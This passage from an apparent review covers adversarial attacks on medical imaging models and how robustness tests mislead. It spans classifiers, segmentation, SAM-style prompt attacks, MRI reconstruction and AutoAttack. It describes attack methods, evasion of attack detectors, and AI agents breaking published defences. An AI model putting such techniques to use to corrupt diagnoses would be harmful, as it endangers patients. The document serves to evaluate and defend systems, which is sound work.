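Defences have improved too. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared seven ways of training networks on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. Their own method trains the network on attacked images and penalises it when its predictions differ between the original image, the attacked image and a version with ordinary alterations. They report that it resisted attacks and changes in contrast better than the alternatives while keeping high accuracy on clean images. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, had already avoided a significant loss of AUC on X-rays by normalising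 clean and attacked images separately within the network.

The perturbation budgets in the 2025 comparison are hard to relate to those of other studies. For training, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used an ε of 2 for X-rays, 0.3 for ultrasound and 0.15 for mammograms. These are probably L2 norms, since an L∞ budget of 2 would exceed the pixel range. If so, spreading them evenly over the image would change each pixel by about two grey levels in the X-rays but only 0.04 of a level in the much larger mammograms. Robustness to a budget that small is weak evidence of robustness to the perturbations that Finlayson and colleagues used.

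### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Many papers state that medical models are less stable than models trained on photographs. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, calls them substantially less stable and cites the accuracies of 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4% at ε = 0.004 reported by Joel and colleagues, who also attacked VGG16 networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives accuracy under PGD.

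| | CT | Mammography | MRI | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image width in pixels | 224 | 116 | 224 | 32 | 32 |
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| ε = 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 86.1% |
| ε = 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| ε = 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 98.9% | 60.0% |

Accuracy on MRI fell below 50% at an ε between 0.001 and 0.002, while for photographs this took an ε above 0.01. But the images differ in size as well as subject. In the theory described earlier, going from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 makes a network about seven times as sensitive to an attack with the same ε, which would account for much of the gap.

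Image size would not explain the whole difference. The mammograms were only 116 pixels wide, for which the theory predicts a factor of 3.6, yet accuracy on them fell below 50% with even smaller perturbations than on MRI. Part of the explanation may be that the CT and mammography networks were mediocre even before any attack. A two-class network that is right three times out of four probably gives many images a score near the threshold, where a small change can flip the prediction. The digits are also an unusually easy comparison, because their strokes are nearly white on a nearly black background.

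Ma and colleagues found steeper loss surfaces around medical images than around photographs, which is separate evidence for greater fragility. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites their finding that attacks on medical images need smaller perturbations, but also their finding that these attacks are easier to detect. Li and colleagues attribute the easier detection to perturbations that spread far beyond the lesion into unrelated areas. To avoid this, *LatAtk* uses a segmentation network to find the lesion and perturbs only that area. Li and colleagues report that the resulting attacks are better hidden than earlier ones and more effective against unfamiliar networks.

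Photograph classifiers are also vulnerable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled the best ones of their day with a single pattern added to many images. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues noted that classifiers with the leading ImageNet defences were only 27.9% accurate under white-box PGD attacks. The accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' photograph classifiers fell below 1% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, even though the images were only 32 pixels wide. At budgets of several grey levels, undefended medical and photograph classifiers both fail almost completely, so any difference between them lies at smaller budgets.

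Medical classifiers as developers usually build them, with large images and two classes, often fail under smaller perturbations than classifiers trained on standard photograph benchmarks, but nobody has shown that the medical content is the reason. A fair test would match medical and photograph classifiers on architecture, image size, number of classes and clean accuracy, then compare how often their predictions flip across a range of perturbation sizes.

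The case that medical classifiers are easier to attack is stronger when "easier" means easier in practice. Finlayson and colleagues point out that hospitals take images from standard positions at standard exposures, so an attacker does not have to allow for the changes in light and angle that affect a road sign seen from a moving car. Experts often disagree about borderline cases, which makes tampering with those images hard to prove. Someone who submitted another patient's image could be caught, because retinas and X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints, but a faint perturbation leaves the identifying details intact. One remedy they propose is for the scanner to store a hash, a short code computed from the image data, as soon as it takes each image. Any later change to a pixel would then be detectable, even if the network remained vulnerable.

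### Existence and frequency

A successful attack proves that a small change to an image can make the classifier mislabel it, and when PGD reduces accuracy to 0%, it has found such a change for every test image. This is the relevant result for a hospital worried about fraud, because a fraudster would look for one.

Attack experiments do not measure how often a scanner would produce a harmful input. Universal patterns are the attacks most like an ordinary fault, since a dirty lens or a defective detector also adds much the same pattern to every image. But an ordinary fault is not designed to change the network's predictions. In Hirano and colleagues' experiments, random patterns with the same L2 norm as the computed ones flipped at most 17% of decisions across all networks and tasks. Unlike random patterns, real faults are often smooth or concentrated in one place, so researchers have to test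 the network on images that contain them to find out how often they change a diagnosis.

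## Attack experiments on segmentation models

To attack a segmentation model, one needs a loss that combines the outputs for thousands of pixels. The simplest choice is the average over all N pixels:

L(x + δ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(x + δ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss at pixel i, usually the cross-entropy, which keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong label.

With this average, the attack may use up its perturbation budget on pixels it has already flipped, because their loss can keep rising. The background can also dominate the average. If a lesion covers 1% of an image, the background contributes 99% of the terms, and the attack may raise the average more by creating false lesions there than by erasing the real one.

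The background distorts the results too, since a model that misses that lesion completely still labels 99% of the pixels correctly. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, measured the effect on everyday photographs. Under one attack, an adversarially trained network labelled 80.8% of all pixels correctly, but only 68.4% of those outside the background.

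Leaving the background out of the attack as well would be a mistake. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) argues that no realistic attacker would alter only the non-background pixels, so a model must be robust everywhere. This matters especially in medicine because a false lesion can only appear in the background.

### How an outline can go wrong

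A perturbation can shift the edge of an outline, erase a lesion from the segmentation or add a false one. In radiotherapy, the treatment plan follows the outline. If the outline has the correct volume but is 5 mm too far to the left, part of the tumour on the right may receive too little radiation, while healthy tissue on the left receives too much.

For follow-up, a small error in size can matter more than one in position. If a round nodule is 20 mm across and the model draws its edge 1 mm too far in on every side, the measured volume is 27% too small. If the outline on the next scan is correct, an unchanged nodule will appear to have grown by 37%.

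Erasing a tumour could leave it out of the treatment plan or make it seem to have disappeared after treatment. An invented lesion could look like a sign that the cancer has spread. The overall Dice coefficient may hardly change in either case. If a patient has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and another of 50, a model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one has a Dice coefficient of 0.998. Studies of patients with several lesions therefore need to count missed and invented lesions separately.

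Two simpler measures help distinguish these errors. Recall is the share of the true lesion's pixels that the model outlines, so it is low when the model misses part of the lesion. Precision is the share of the outlined pixels that belong to the lesion, so it is low when the model outlines tissue outside the lesion.

### Similar accuracy, different robustness

In 2018, *Generalizability vs. Robustness* compared three networks that outlined structures throughout the brain on MRI. It used the Dense Adversary Generation attack, which avoids the background problem by summing the loss over a chosen set of non-background pixels.

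The attack pushes the network's output towards a false map. The experiment used three kinds of false map. One labelled the whole brain as background, one gave a small share of pixels a random wrong label, and one enlarged a single structure. The perturbations came from independently trained networks, so these were transferred attacks. The table gives the Dice coefficient, averaged over those networks.

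| Network | Unchanged images | All background | Scattered pixels | One structure enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| U-Net | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| DenseNet | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

U-Net and DenseNet were equally accurate on unchanged images, but DenseNet was far more accurate under every attack, a difference that a test on clean images alone would not have shown. Rician noise, set to leave the images about as similar to the originals as the attacks did, lowered Dice by about 10 points for U-Net and 1 for DenseNet. The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence of robustness, because an attack that changes only one structure leaves most of the segmentation map correct even when it fully succeeds.

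The skin-lesion classifiers in the same paper are harder to rank. Inception V4 and MobileNet were both about 80% accurate on clean images, and fell to averages of 63% and 56% under attack. The paper treats Inception V3's smaller drop, from 71% to 64%, as a sign of robustness, but this model was hardly more accurate than Inception V4 under attack and much less accurate on clean images.

The brain experiment was also small. It used 27 scans, about a fifth of them for testing, so the results rest on five or six brains. The mean squared change to the images was between 0.002 and 0.004, which the paper calls extremely small. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that would be a typical change of 11 to 16 grey levels, well above the five-level limit that Finlayson and colleagues used on classifiers.

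Later comparisons have produced different rankings of which designs are most robust. Malik and Saeed (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, attacked networks on four sets of three-dimensional scans. Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, were more robust than convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. *Benchmarking the robustness of segmentation methods* found the opposite on breast ultrasound. The designs also differ in size and training, and Malik and Saeed found that large-scale training improved robustness. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from attacking both on the kind of images it uses than from either ranking.

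### Thyroid nodules on ultrasound

The most detailed recent experiment is *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, November 2026). It used video clips of 192 thyroid nodules from 167 patients at one hospital. Dietrich and McShannon trained a U-Net on 140 nodules, used 21 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 31, with no patient in more than one group. The model's mean Dice score on unchanged images was 0.76.

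The attacks were black-box, and the attacker could see only the outline the model produced, not its scores. Each attack had 500 queries per clip, in 50 rounds of 10 candidate images, and altered only the clip's middle frame.

They designed two attacks specifically for ultrasound:

- The speckle attack imitates the grainy texture of ultrasound. It multiplies the image by smoothed random noise, concentrated near the edge of the model's outline.
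- The frequency attack treats the image as a sum of waves and randomly shifts those of intermediate width, which carry much of the tissue's texture.

SimBA, a general-purpose attack run for comparison, changes one pixel at a time by 0.05 and keeps each change that lowers Dice. The speckle attack lowered Dice from 0.76 to 0.47, the frequency attack to 0.65, and SimBA only to 0.75.

Dietrich and McShannon suggest that attacks designed for ultrasound may be much more effective than generic ones. But the attacks differed greatly in size. SimBA's average L2 norm was 0.29, equivalent to changing about 34 of the 65,536 pixels. The speckle attack's norm was 5.9 and the frequency attack's was 5.0, equivalent to changing every pixel by five or six grey levels. A fair comparison would give all three the same L2 budget.

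Dietrich and McShannon did not ask sonographers or radiologists whether they could see the changes, so it is also unclear how visible they were. The speckle attack changed at least one pixel by about 69 grey levels in a typical image. Its mean similarity score (SSIM) was 0.94, and the frequency attack's was 0.82. Both scores fall in the two mildest of the five severity levels in *MedFM-Robust*.

The candidates are random draws within preset ranges, so the search is closer to picking the most harmful of 500 noisy images than to following a gradient. Without the average Dice over single random draws as a control, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search and how much from speckle-like noise in general.

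The attacker also had the radiologist's outline, which a real one would probably lack, and the search used it to calculate Dice after each query. Without the outline, an attacker would have to move the prediction away from the model's original one, which would sometimes correct a mistake. Dietrich and McShannon therefore describe the experiment as a stress test, not a simulation of a real attack.

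### Defences applied when the model is used

Dietrich and McShannon also tested three defences that change the input without retraining the model. Denoising blurs the image slightly and then replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Randomised preprocessing averages the model's output over five randomly resized and blurred copies. The third defence makes five copies with a wider range of alterations and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

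Against the speckle attack, denoising raised Dice by 0.10, randomised preprocessing by 0.09 and the weighted average by 0.08. All three gains were statistically significant. Against the frequency attack, the gains were 0.01 to 0.02, and none was significant. With 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains that small, so it does not rule out a slight benefit.

The other measures give a less favourable picture of denoising. HD95 is the boundary distance described earlier, and lower is better.

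| Images | Defence | Dice | Precision | Recall | HD95 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 32.9 |
| Unchanged | Denoising | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
| Speckle attack | None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 47.6 |
| Speckle attack | Denoising | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 49.6 |
| Frequency attack | None | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 40.9 |
| Frequency attack | Denoising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 48.5 |

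Dietrich and McShannon conclude from Dice scores that denoising does negligible harm to segmentation of unchanged images. But on those images it raised boundary error (HD95) by 24%, and raised recall by as much as it lowered precision. The model was probably drawing larger outlines. This would also explain much of the recall that denoising seemed to recover under the frequency attack, since denoising raised recall by 0.07 under that attack and by 0.05 with no attack. HD95 varied widely between clips, so the boundary result needs a larger test.

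Dietrich and McShannon computed each perturbation against the undefended model and then applied the defence. An attacker who knew about the denoising could apply it to every candidate during the search and keep the perturbations that still worked, so the defence may gain less than 0.10 against such an attacker.

The effect also varied widely between patients, which the average does not show. Under the speckle attack, the drop in Dice ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 depending on the clip. Doctors use the size of a thyroid nodule to decide what to do about it, and the larger errors could change the measured size. The study did not measure diameters or volumes, so we can't tell from it how many decisions would have changed.

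Pixel accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 under the speckle attack because most of the pixels it counts are background. Reporting only pixel accuracy would have made a serious failure look trivial.

### A wavelet-based defence

In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a filter into a segmentation network and trained the two together. The filter uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each block of 2 by 2 pixels with four numbers. For a block with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, one number, (a + b + c + d)/2, measures overall brightness. Two others measure the left-right and top-bottom differences. The last, (a − b − c + d)/2, measures diagonal detail.

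Noise and adversarial perturbations often add a lot of fine detail, and Lu and colleagues consider the diagonal detail especially sensitive to noise. Their filter therefore removes the diagonal detail, keeps the brightness, applies learned weights to the horizontal and vertical detail, and then rebuilds the image. The network adds features from the filtered image to features from the original, so the perturbation can still enter through the unfiltered path.

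The defence also adds small random noise to the network's internal layers during training and includes a module that combines information over strips of different lengths. Lu and colleagues tested the whole system on three datasets, using PGD attacks bounded in the L∞ or L2 norm. The table gives Dice coefficients.

| Images | Network | Unchanged | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, CT | U-Net | 0.867 | 0.376 | 0.769 |
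| Lung nodules, CT | With defence | 0.873 | 0.695 | 0.822 |
| Liver tumours, MRI | U-Net | 0.764 | 0.218 | 0.641 |
| Liver tumours, MRI | With defence | 0.782 | 0.488 | 0.742 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | U-Net | 0.830 | 0.376 | 0.635 |
| Thyroid nodules, ultrasound | With defence | 0.891 | 0.654 | 0.864 |

The defence helped in every case and did not lower accuracy on unchanged images. When Lu and colleagues added its parts one at a time on thyroid ultrasound, Dice under the L∞ attack rose from 0.406 to 0.502 with the multi-scale module, to 0.628 with the training noise, and to 0.654 with the wavelet filter. The training noise contributed about half of this improvement, and the filter only about a tenth.

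Adversarial training alone worked better than the new defence, the wavelet-based network. On the lung scans under the L∞ attack, an ordinary U-Net with adversarial training had a Dice of 0.763, compared with 0.695 for the wavelet-based network without it. Combining the two defences raised the Dice to 0.871, almost the same as the wavelet-based network's score on unchanged images without adversarial training.

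Such a small loss could mean that the network is very robust or that the attack was weak. Lu and colleagues describe the budget only as "standard", so readers can't tell how large the perturbations were. Caution is warranted because Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, ran several many-step attacks on segmentation networks that earlier papers had called robust, and found that a number of the networks were not robust at all.

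The lung test was also limited because Lu and colleagues cropped each image to a nodule with a 10-pixel margin, so the network never had to find a nodule in a whole scan. The results are good evidence about shifted boundaries, but they provide little evidence about other important errors, such as missing small lesions or marking false ones elsewhere in the lung.

Networks can also be trained against frequency-domain perturbations, which the thyroid defences failed to remove. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (2023) trained networks on three-dimensional scans with these perturbations and reports better robustness to both frequency-based and ordinary voxel-based attacks.

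### Models that take a prompt

Many recent segmentation models need a prompt as well as an image. With the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a user draws a box around an object or clicks on it, and the model outlines the object. MedSAM is a version of SAM trained further on 1.57 million pairs of medical images and outlines. A change to either the image or the prompt can make these models fail.

*DarkSAM* (2024) introduced a single perturbation that stops SAM from outlining objects in many different images, wherever the user clicks or draws to prompt it.

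In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) attacked CLIPSeg, a model that takes a written description as its prompt. On heart ultrasound, PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about three grey levels, lowered Dice from 0.90 to 0.47. On skin photographs, PGD lowered it only from 0.92 to 0.89.

PGD seems to have malfunctioned in the skin experiment, so the result is not good evidence of robustness. PGD did less damage than FGSM at every budget, and Dice was still 0.83 at a budget of 0.5, where any working attack should succeed. Budathoki and Dhakal suggest that colour images are harder to attack because an attack on one colour channel leaves the other two intact. But FGSM and PGD can change all three channels at once, so a fault in the PGD attack is a more likely explanation.

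Ordinary users can cause large changes through the prompt alone. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 people to draw boxes around objects in 500 images, with 50 people for each image. They gave these boxes to several models and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. IoU is stricter than Dice. The table gives the mean IoU, followed by its typical standard deviation across different people's boxes for the same image.

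| Model | Heart MRI | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| SAM (smallest version tested) | 0.83 ± 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |
| MedSAM | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| SAM-Med2D | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.11 |

Training on medical data did not make the models consistently better or less sensitive to the user. The participants were paid online workers who had seen the target area for only three seconds, and half of them used phones or other mobile devices. Radiologists would probably draw more consistent boxes. Even so, Moskalenko and colleagues found boxes that differed by a single pixel but produced very different outlines. Box accuracy was also only weakly related to outline accuracy, so asking users to draw more carefully might not help much.

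They then attacked the box while leaving the image unchanged. The attack uses gradients to move the box's four edges, with a penalty for boxes unlike those that people drew. On breast ultrasound, the smallest SAM had an IoU of 0.78 with a box that fitted the lesion exactly and 0.56 with the worst plausible box. One version of the newer SAM 2.1 fell from 0.80 to 0.47.

Random errors in the box can do much less harm. *Synergistic Modality-and-Slice Memory Framework for Cross-Modal 3D Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) shifted each edge of the box by a random distance of up to 20 pixels. Its model's Dice score fell only from 0.795 to 0.772 on one set of brain tumours and from 0.838 to 0.821 on another. The comparison is loose because the model is different, but the result fits the gap found between random and adversarial changes to images.

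The type of prompt can matter more than its position. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MedSAM on degraded medical images and found a Dice score of 0.80 with boxes but only 0.20 with three clicked points. MedSAM also scored about 0.20 with points on clean images, so image quality was not the cause. Its developers had trained it only with boxes, so points were an unfamiliar kind of input.

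How a developer adapts a model to a new task can also affect its stability. *MedFM-Robust* compared full retraining with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. It tested simulated image defects, not attacks, and reports that LoRA nearly doubled the average loss of IoU. Most of the difference came from SAM-Med2D. For general defects such as noise and blur, its average loss was 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 after full retraining, compared with 0.025 and 0.021 for MedSAM. These results support retesting each model after it is adapted, but they don't justify a general rule against LoRA.

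### Attacks on image reconstruction

Some networks produce the image that doctors and other models later read. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, called k-space data, and software converts them into a picture. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) attacked two reconstruction networks by changing each k-space value by at most one millionth, measured in the data's raw units and so not comparable with a pixel budget. The perturbation changed images converted without a network by only about 1% to 2%, but it changed the networks' reconstructions by 10% to 76% on average, depending on the network and the type of scan. The attack aimed to add a short white line to the centre of the image, but it often caused wider distortions, such as false folds in the brain or a misshapen knee joint. Standard measures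 of image quality could not reliably separate the attacked reconstructions from normal ones. A segmentation model given such an image would outline anatomy that does not exist, even if the model were perfectly robust, and a hash computed from the finished image would not reveal the tampering. Buğday and colleagues suggest that ordinary noise could cause the same kind of error, but they report no test with random noise of the same size, so their experiment does not show how often this would happen.

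## Studies of how robustness tests mislead

A model can score high under attack because it is robust or because the attack is faulty, and the score alone doesn't show which. Budathoki and Dhakal's PGD attack on skin photographs was probably faulty.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a stronger set of attacks on 49 networks from published papers on defences, which classified everyday photographs or handwritten digits. For 48 of the networks, accuracy under these attacks was lower than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8.

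### Attacks that are too weak

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. With too few steps, an attack may not be able to make the full change it is allowed. If each pixel may change by up to eight grey levels and each step changes it by half a level, ten steps of PGD can move a pixel by only five levels. But adding steps does not always help. Croce and Hein found that, with a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps. Very small steps avoided this plateau but did not give better results.

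### Hidden gradients

PGD can also fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction, even though harmful perturbations exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. One cause is extreme confidence. If p is the probability that a two-class network gives the correct class, and z is its internal score for each class, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇ₓL = (1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_correct)

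When p is very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein found this in a photograph classifier with 81% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was still 80% under PGD with the usual loss, but only 41% when they changed the loss. Dividing all the network's internal scores by a constant also made PGD far more effective, although it changes none of the network's decisions.

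Athalye and colleagues identified three forms of the problem, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists as shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A defence shatters gradients if it includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker can still run the real operation but use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Stochastic gradients come from random steps in the defence, which the attacker can counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in their tests and reduced the accuracy of one randomised defence from a published 52.8% to 26.3%.

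Simple checks can reveal masking. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one, so it should lower accuracy less. One of the 49 networks had a published adversarial accuracy of 52.4%. The best gradient-based attack reduced this to 32%, but a black-box attack that tried random changes reduced it to 20%, so the gradients were misleading. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports another warning sign described earlier, in which a network kept 16% accuracy under a multi-step attack with an unlimited budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that researchers still miss such signs, since two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was unreliable.

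### Defences tested against attacks that ignore them

An adaptive attack is designed to take the defence into account. A test without one shows only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. Dietrich and McShannon's test of denoising had this limit, because they computed the attack before they denoised the thyroid images.

Programs that detect attacked medical images have the same weakness. A classifier converts an image into a list of numbers called features. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) reports that ordinary attacks push the features of medical images far outside their normal range, which makes the attacked images easy to detect. The paper's own attack adds a loss term that keeps the features close to those of clean images, and it evades such detectors. Ma and colleagues' finding that attacked medical images are easy to detect therefore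 applies to attackers who don't try to evade detection.

Some defences survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image to remove the perturbation. One collapsed when the attack replaced the defence's misleading gradients with a substitute, but two that rebuilt more realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

### AutoAttack

The usual remedy for weak testing is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without any settings for the user to choose. It combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

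- A version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, returning to the best image found so far.
- The same method with a different loss, which rescaling the network's scores cannot hide. It aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 random trials per image.

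AutoAttack must be modified for many medical models. The loss in its second attack divides by a quantity that includes the third- and fourth-highest class scores, but a yes-or-no classifier has only two scores. An evaluator could use the difference between those two scores instead, but the result would not be a standard AutoAttack score.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The table shows some of the ranking's results for small photographs at a budget of 8/255. The last column includes attacks adapted to each defence.

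| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Top-ranked network (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

AutoAttack alone would have put MeanSparse first. AutoAttack's robustness estimates are usually close for adversarially trained networks but can be far off for unusual designs, so RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Researchers also run shortened versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images, and it left out the FAB attack, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those in the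 ranking.

Adaptive attacks take expert time, but AI may make them routine. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that a group of AI agents could break 37% of real published defences without human help. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, which are now well out of date, so today's figure is probably much higher.

### Scores that are too pessimistic

An attack score can also make a model look less reliable than it would be in a hospital, partly because white-box attacks assume full access to the model.

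Robustness tests can also mislead because the largest pixel change they allow is often unrelated to the scanner's noise. For a CT window 400 HU wide, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of 13 HU, slightly less than the average noise in Weaver and colleagues' chest scans. For a window 1,500 HU wide, it allows 47 HU, more than twice that noise.

Most attacks also use the correct diagnosis, which let Finlayson and colleagues' attacks reduce both accuracy and AUC to zero. A fraudster would have little reason to make every result wrong. A dishonest clinic might instead make every result positive. Accuracy would then equal the share of patients with the disease, even though the model would be just as vulnerable.

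### How much the attacker's substitute matters

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker knows less about the target. They computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a substitute network, without querying the target, and then transferred them to the target.

The experiments used 88,702 retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease, 112,120 chest X-rays for 14 chest conditions, and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue for the spread of breast cancer. The network designs were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The main limit on the change to each pixel was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels.

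The first comparison was between networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and networks that started from random weights. The target and the substitute learned from the same medical images. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both designs.

| Pre-trained networks | Designs | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (no attack) | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
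| None (no attack) | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Target and substitute | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Target and substitute | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Neither | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neither | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Target only | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Target only | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, attack images made with one pre-trained network reduced the AUC of another pre-trained network of the same design to zero. When only the target network was pre-trained, its AUC was still 0.80. The effect of shared pre-training was smaller for chest X-rays and reversed for lymph node images, where pre-training had not improved performance on unaltered images. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of what they learned in pre-training when it helps with the medical task, which makes them more alike. Identical starting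 weights can't fully explain the effect, because shared pre-training also made attacks between networks of different designs more effective.

These results affect how to interpret Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 transfer experiments, because the target and substitute models had the same design, pre-training and medical data. Those conditions are nearly ideal for an attacker.

To test the effect of the training data, Bortsova and colleagues split each collection by patient. When the target and substitute networks had the same design and no pre-training, the attacked retinal network had an AUC of 0.44 if the substitute was trained on the same images as the target. The AUC rose to 0.56 if the substitute was trained on an equal number of other patients' images, and to 0.75 with half as many. For lymph node images, changing the substitute's training data raised the AUC from 0.41 to 0.67. When the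 retinal substitute had both a different design and the smaller set of other patients' images, the target's AUC under attack was 0.80, close to its clean AUC of 0.86. All the images still came from the same collection, so an attack made with a substitute trained on another hospital's images might be even weaker.

Target networks trained on only a tenth of the images were harder to attack, but this resistance was not always useful. Without pre-training, the retinal network's AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60 under attack, but 0.61 is too close to chance for a screening tool. With pre-training, its AUC was 0.88 on unaltered images, and an attack made with a pre-trained substitute network of the same design reduced it to 0.13.

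### Perturbation size and the shuffled control

Bortsova and colleagues also varied the budget from 0.01 to 0.06. As a control, they randomly shuffled the pixel values within each adversarial perturbation. Shuffling preserves the L2 and L∞ norms, but the perturbation no longer matches the network's gradient. The table gives the AUC for retinal networks without pre-training, which was 0.86 with no attack.

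| Budget (−1 to 1 scale) | FGSM | FGSM, shuffled | PGD | PGD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

At a perturbation size of 0.02, almost all the damage came from how the changes were arranged. At 0.06, the shuffled FGSM perturbation caused about a quarter as much loss as the unshuffled one, so part of that result reflects ordinary sensitivity to noise. Shuffling turns any smooth patches in the perturbation into fine grain, so the control cannot show how the network would respond to smooth changes that don't depend on its gradient, such as uneven lighting.

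FGSM did more damage than PGD at most of these perturbation budgets, although PGD is normally stronger with white-box access. PGD's extra steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute model. FGSM also altered the images more, as measured by the similarity index SSIM.

For every image type, a larger perturbation budget made the attack more effective but easier to see. On X-rays, the perturbation was already faintly visible at a budget of 0.02. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without access to the model. They judged visibility themselves, by eye and with SSIM, and recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

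They advise evaluators to report both a worst-case estimate and a realistic one in which the substitute model differs from the target model. That is sensible, but their own realistic estimate could be too optimistic, because an attacker who could query the target or combine several substitutes might do better.

### A comparison of seven models and seven attacks

In their 2026 comparison, Curl and colleagues built transferred attacks from several substitute networks combined. Averaged over all models and datasets, these attacks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with about 81% for attacks built from a single network.

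One study ran seven attacks at five budgets on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using images of tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Across 3,500 combinations, attack success was almost unrelated to image quality or the size of the perturbation. The correlation was −0.11 with SSIM and −0.04 with PSNR, which both measure image quality, and 0.03 with the L2 norm, which measures perturbation size. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

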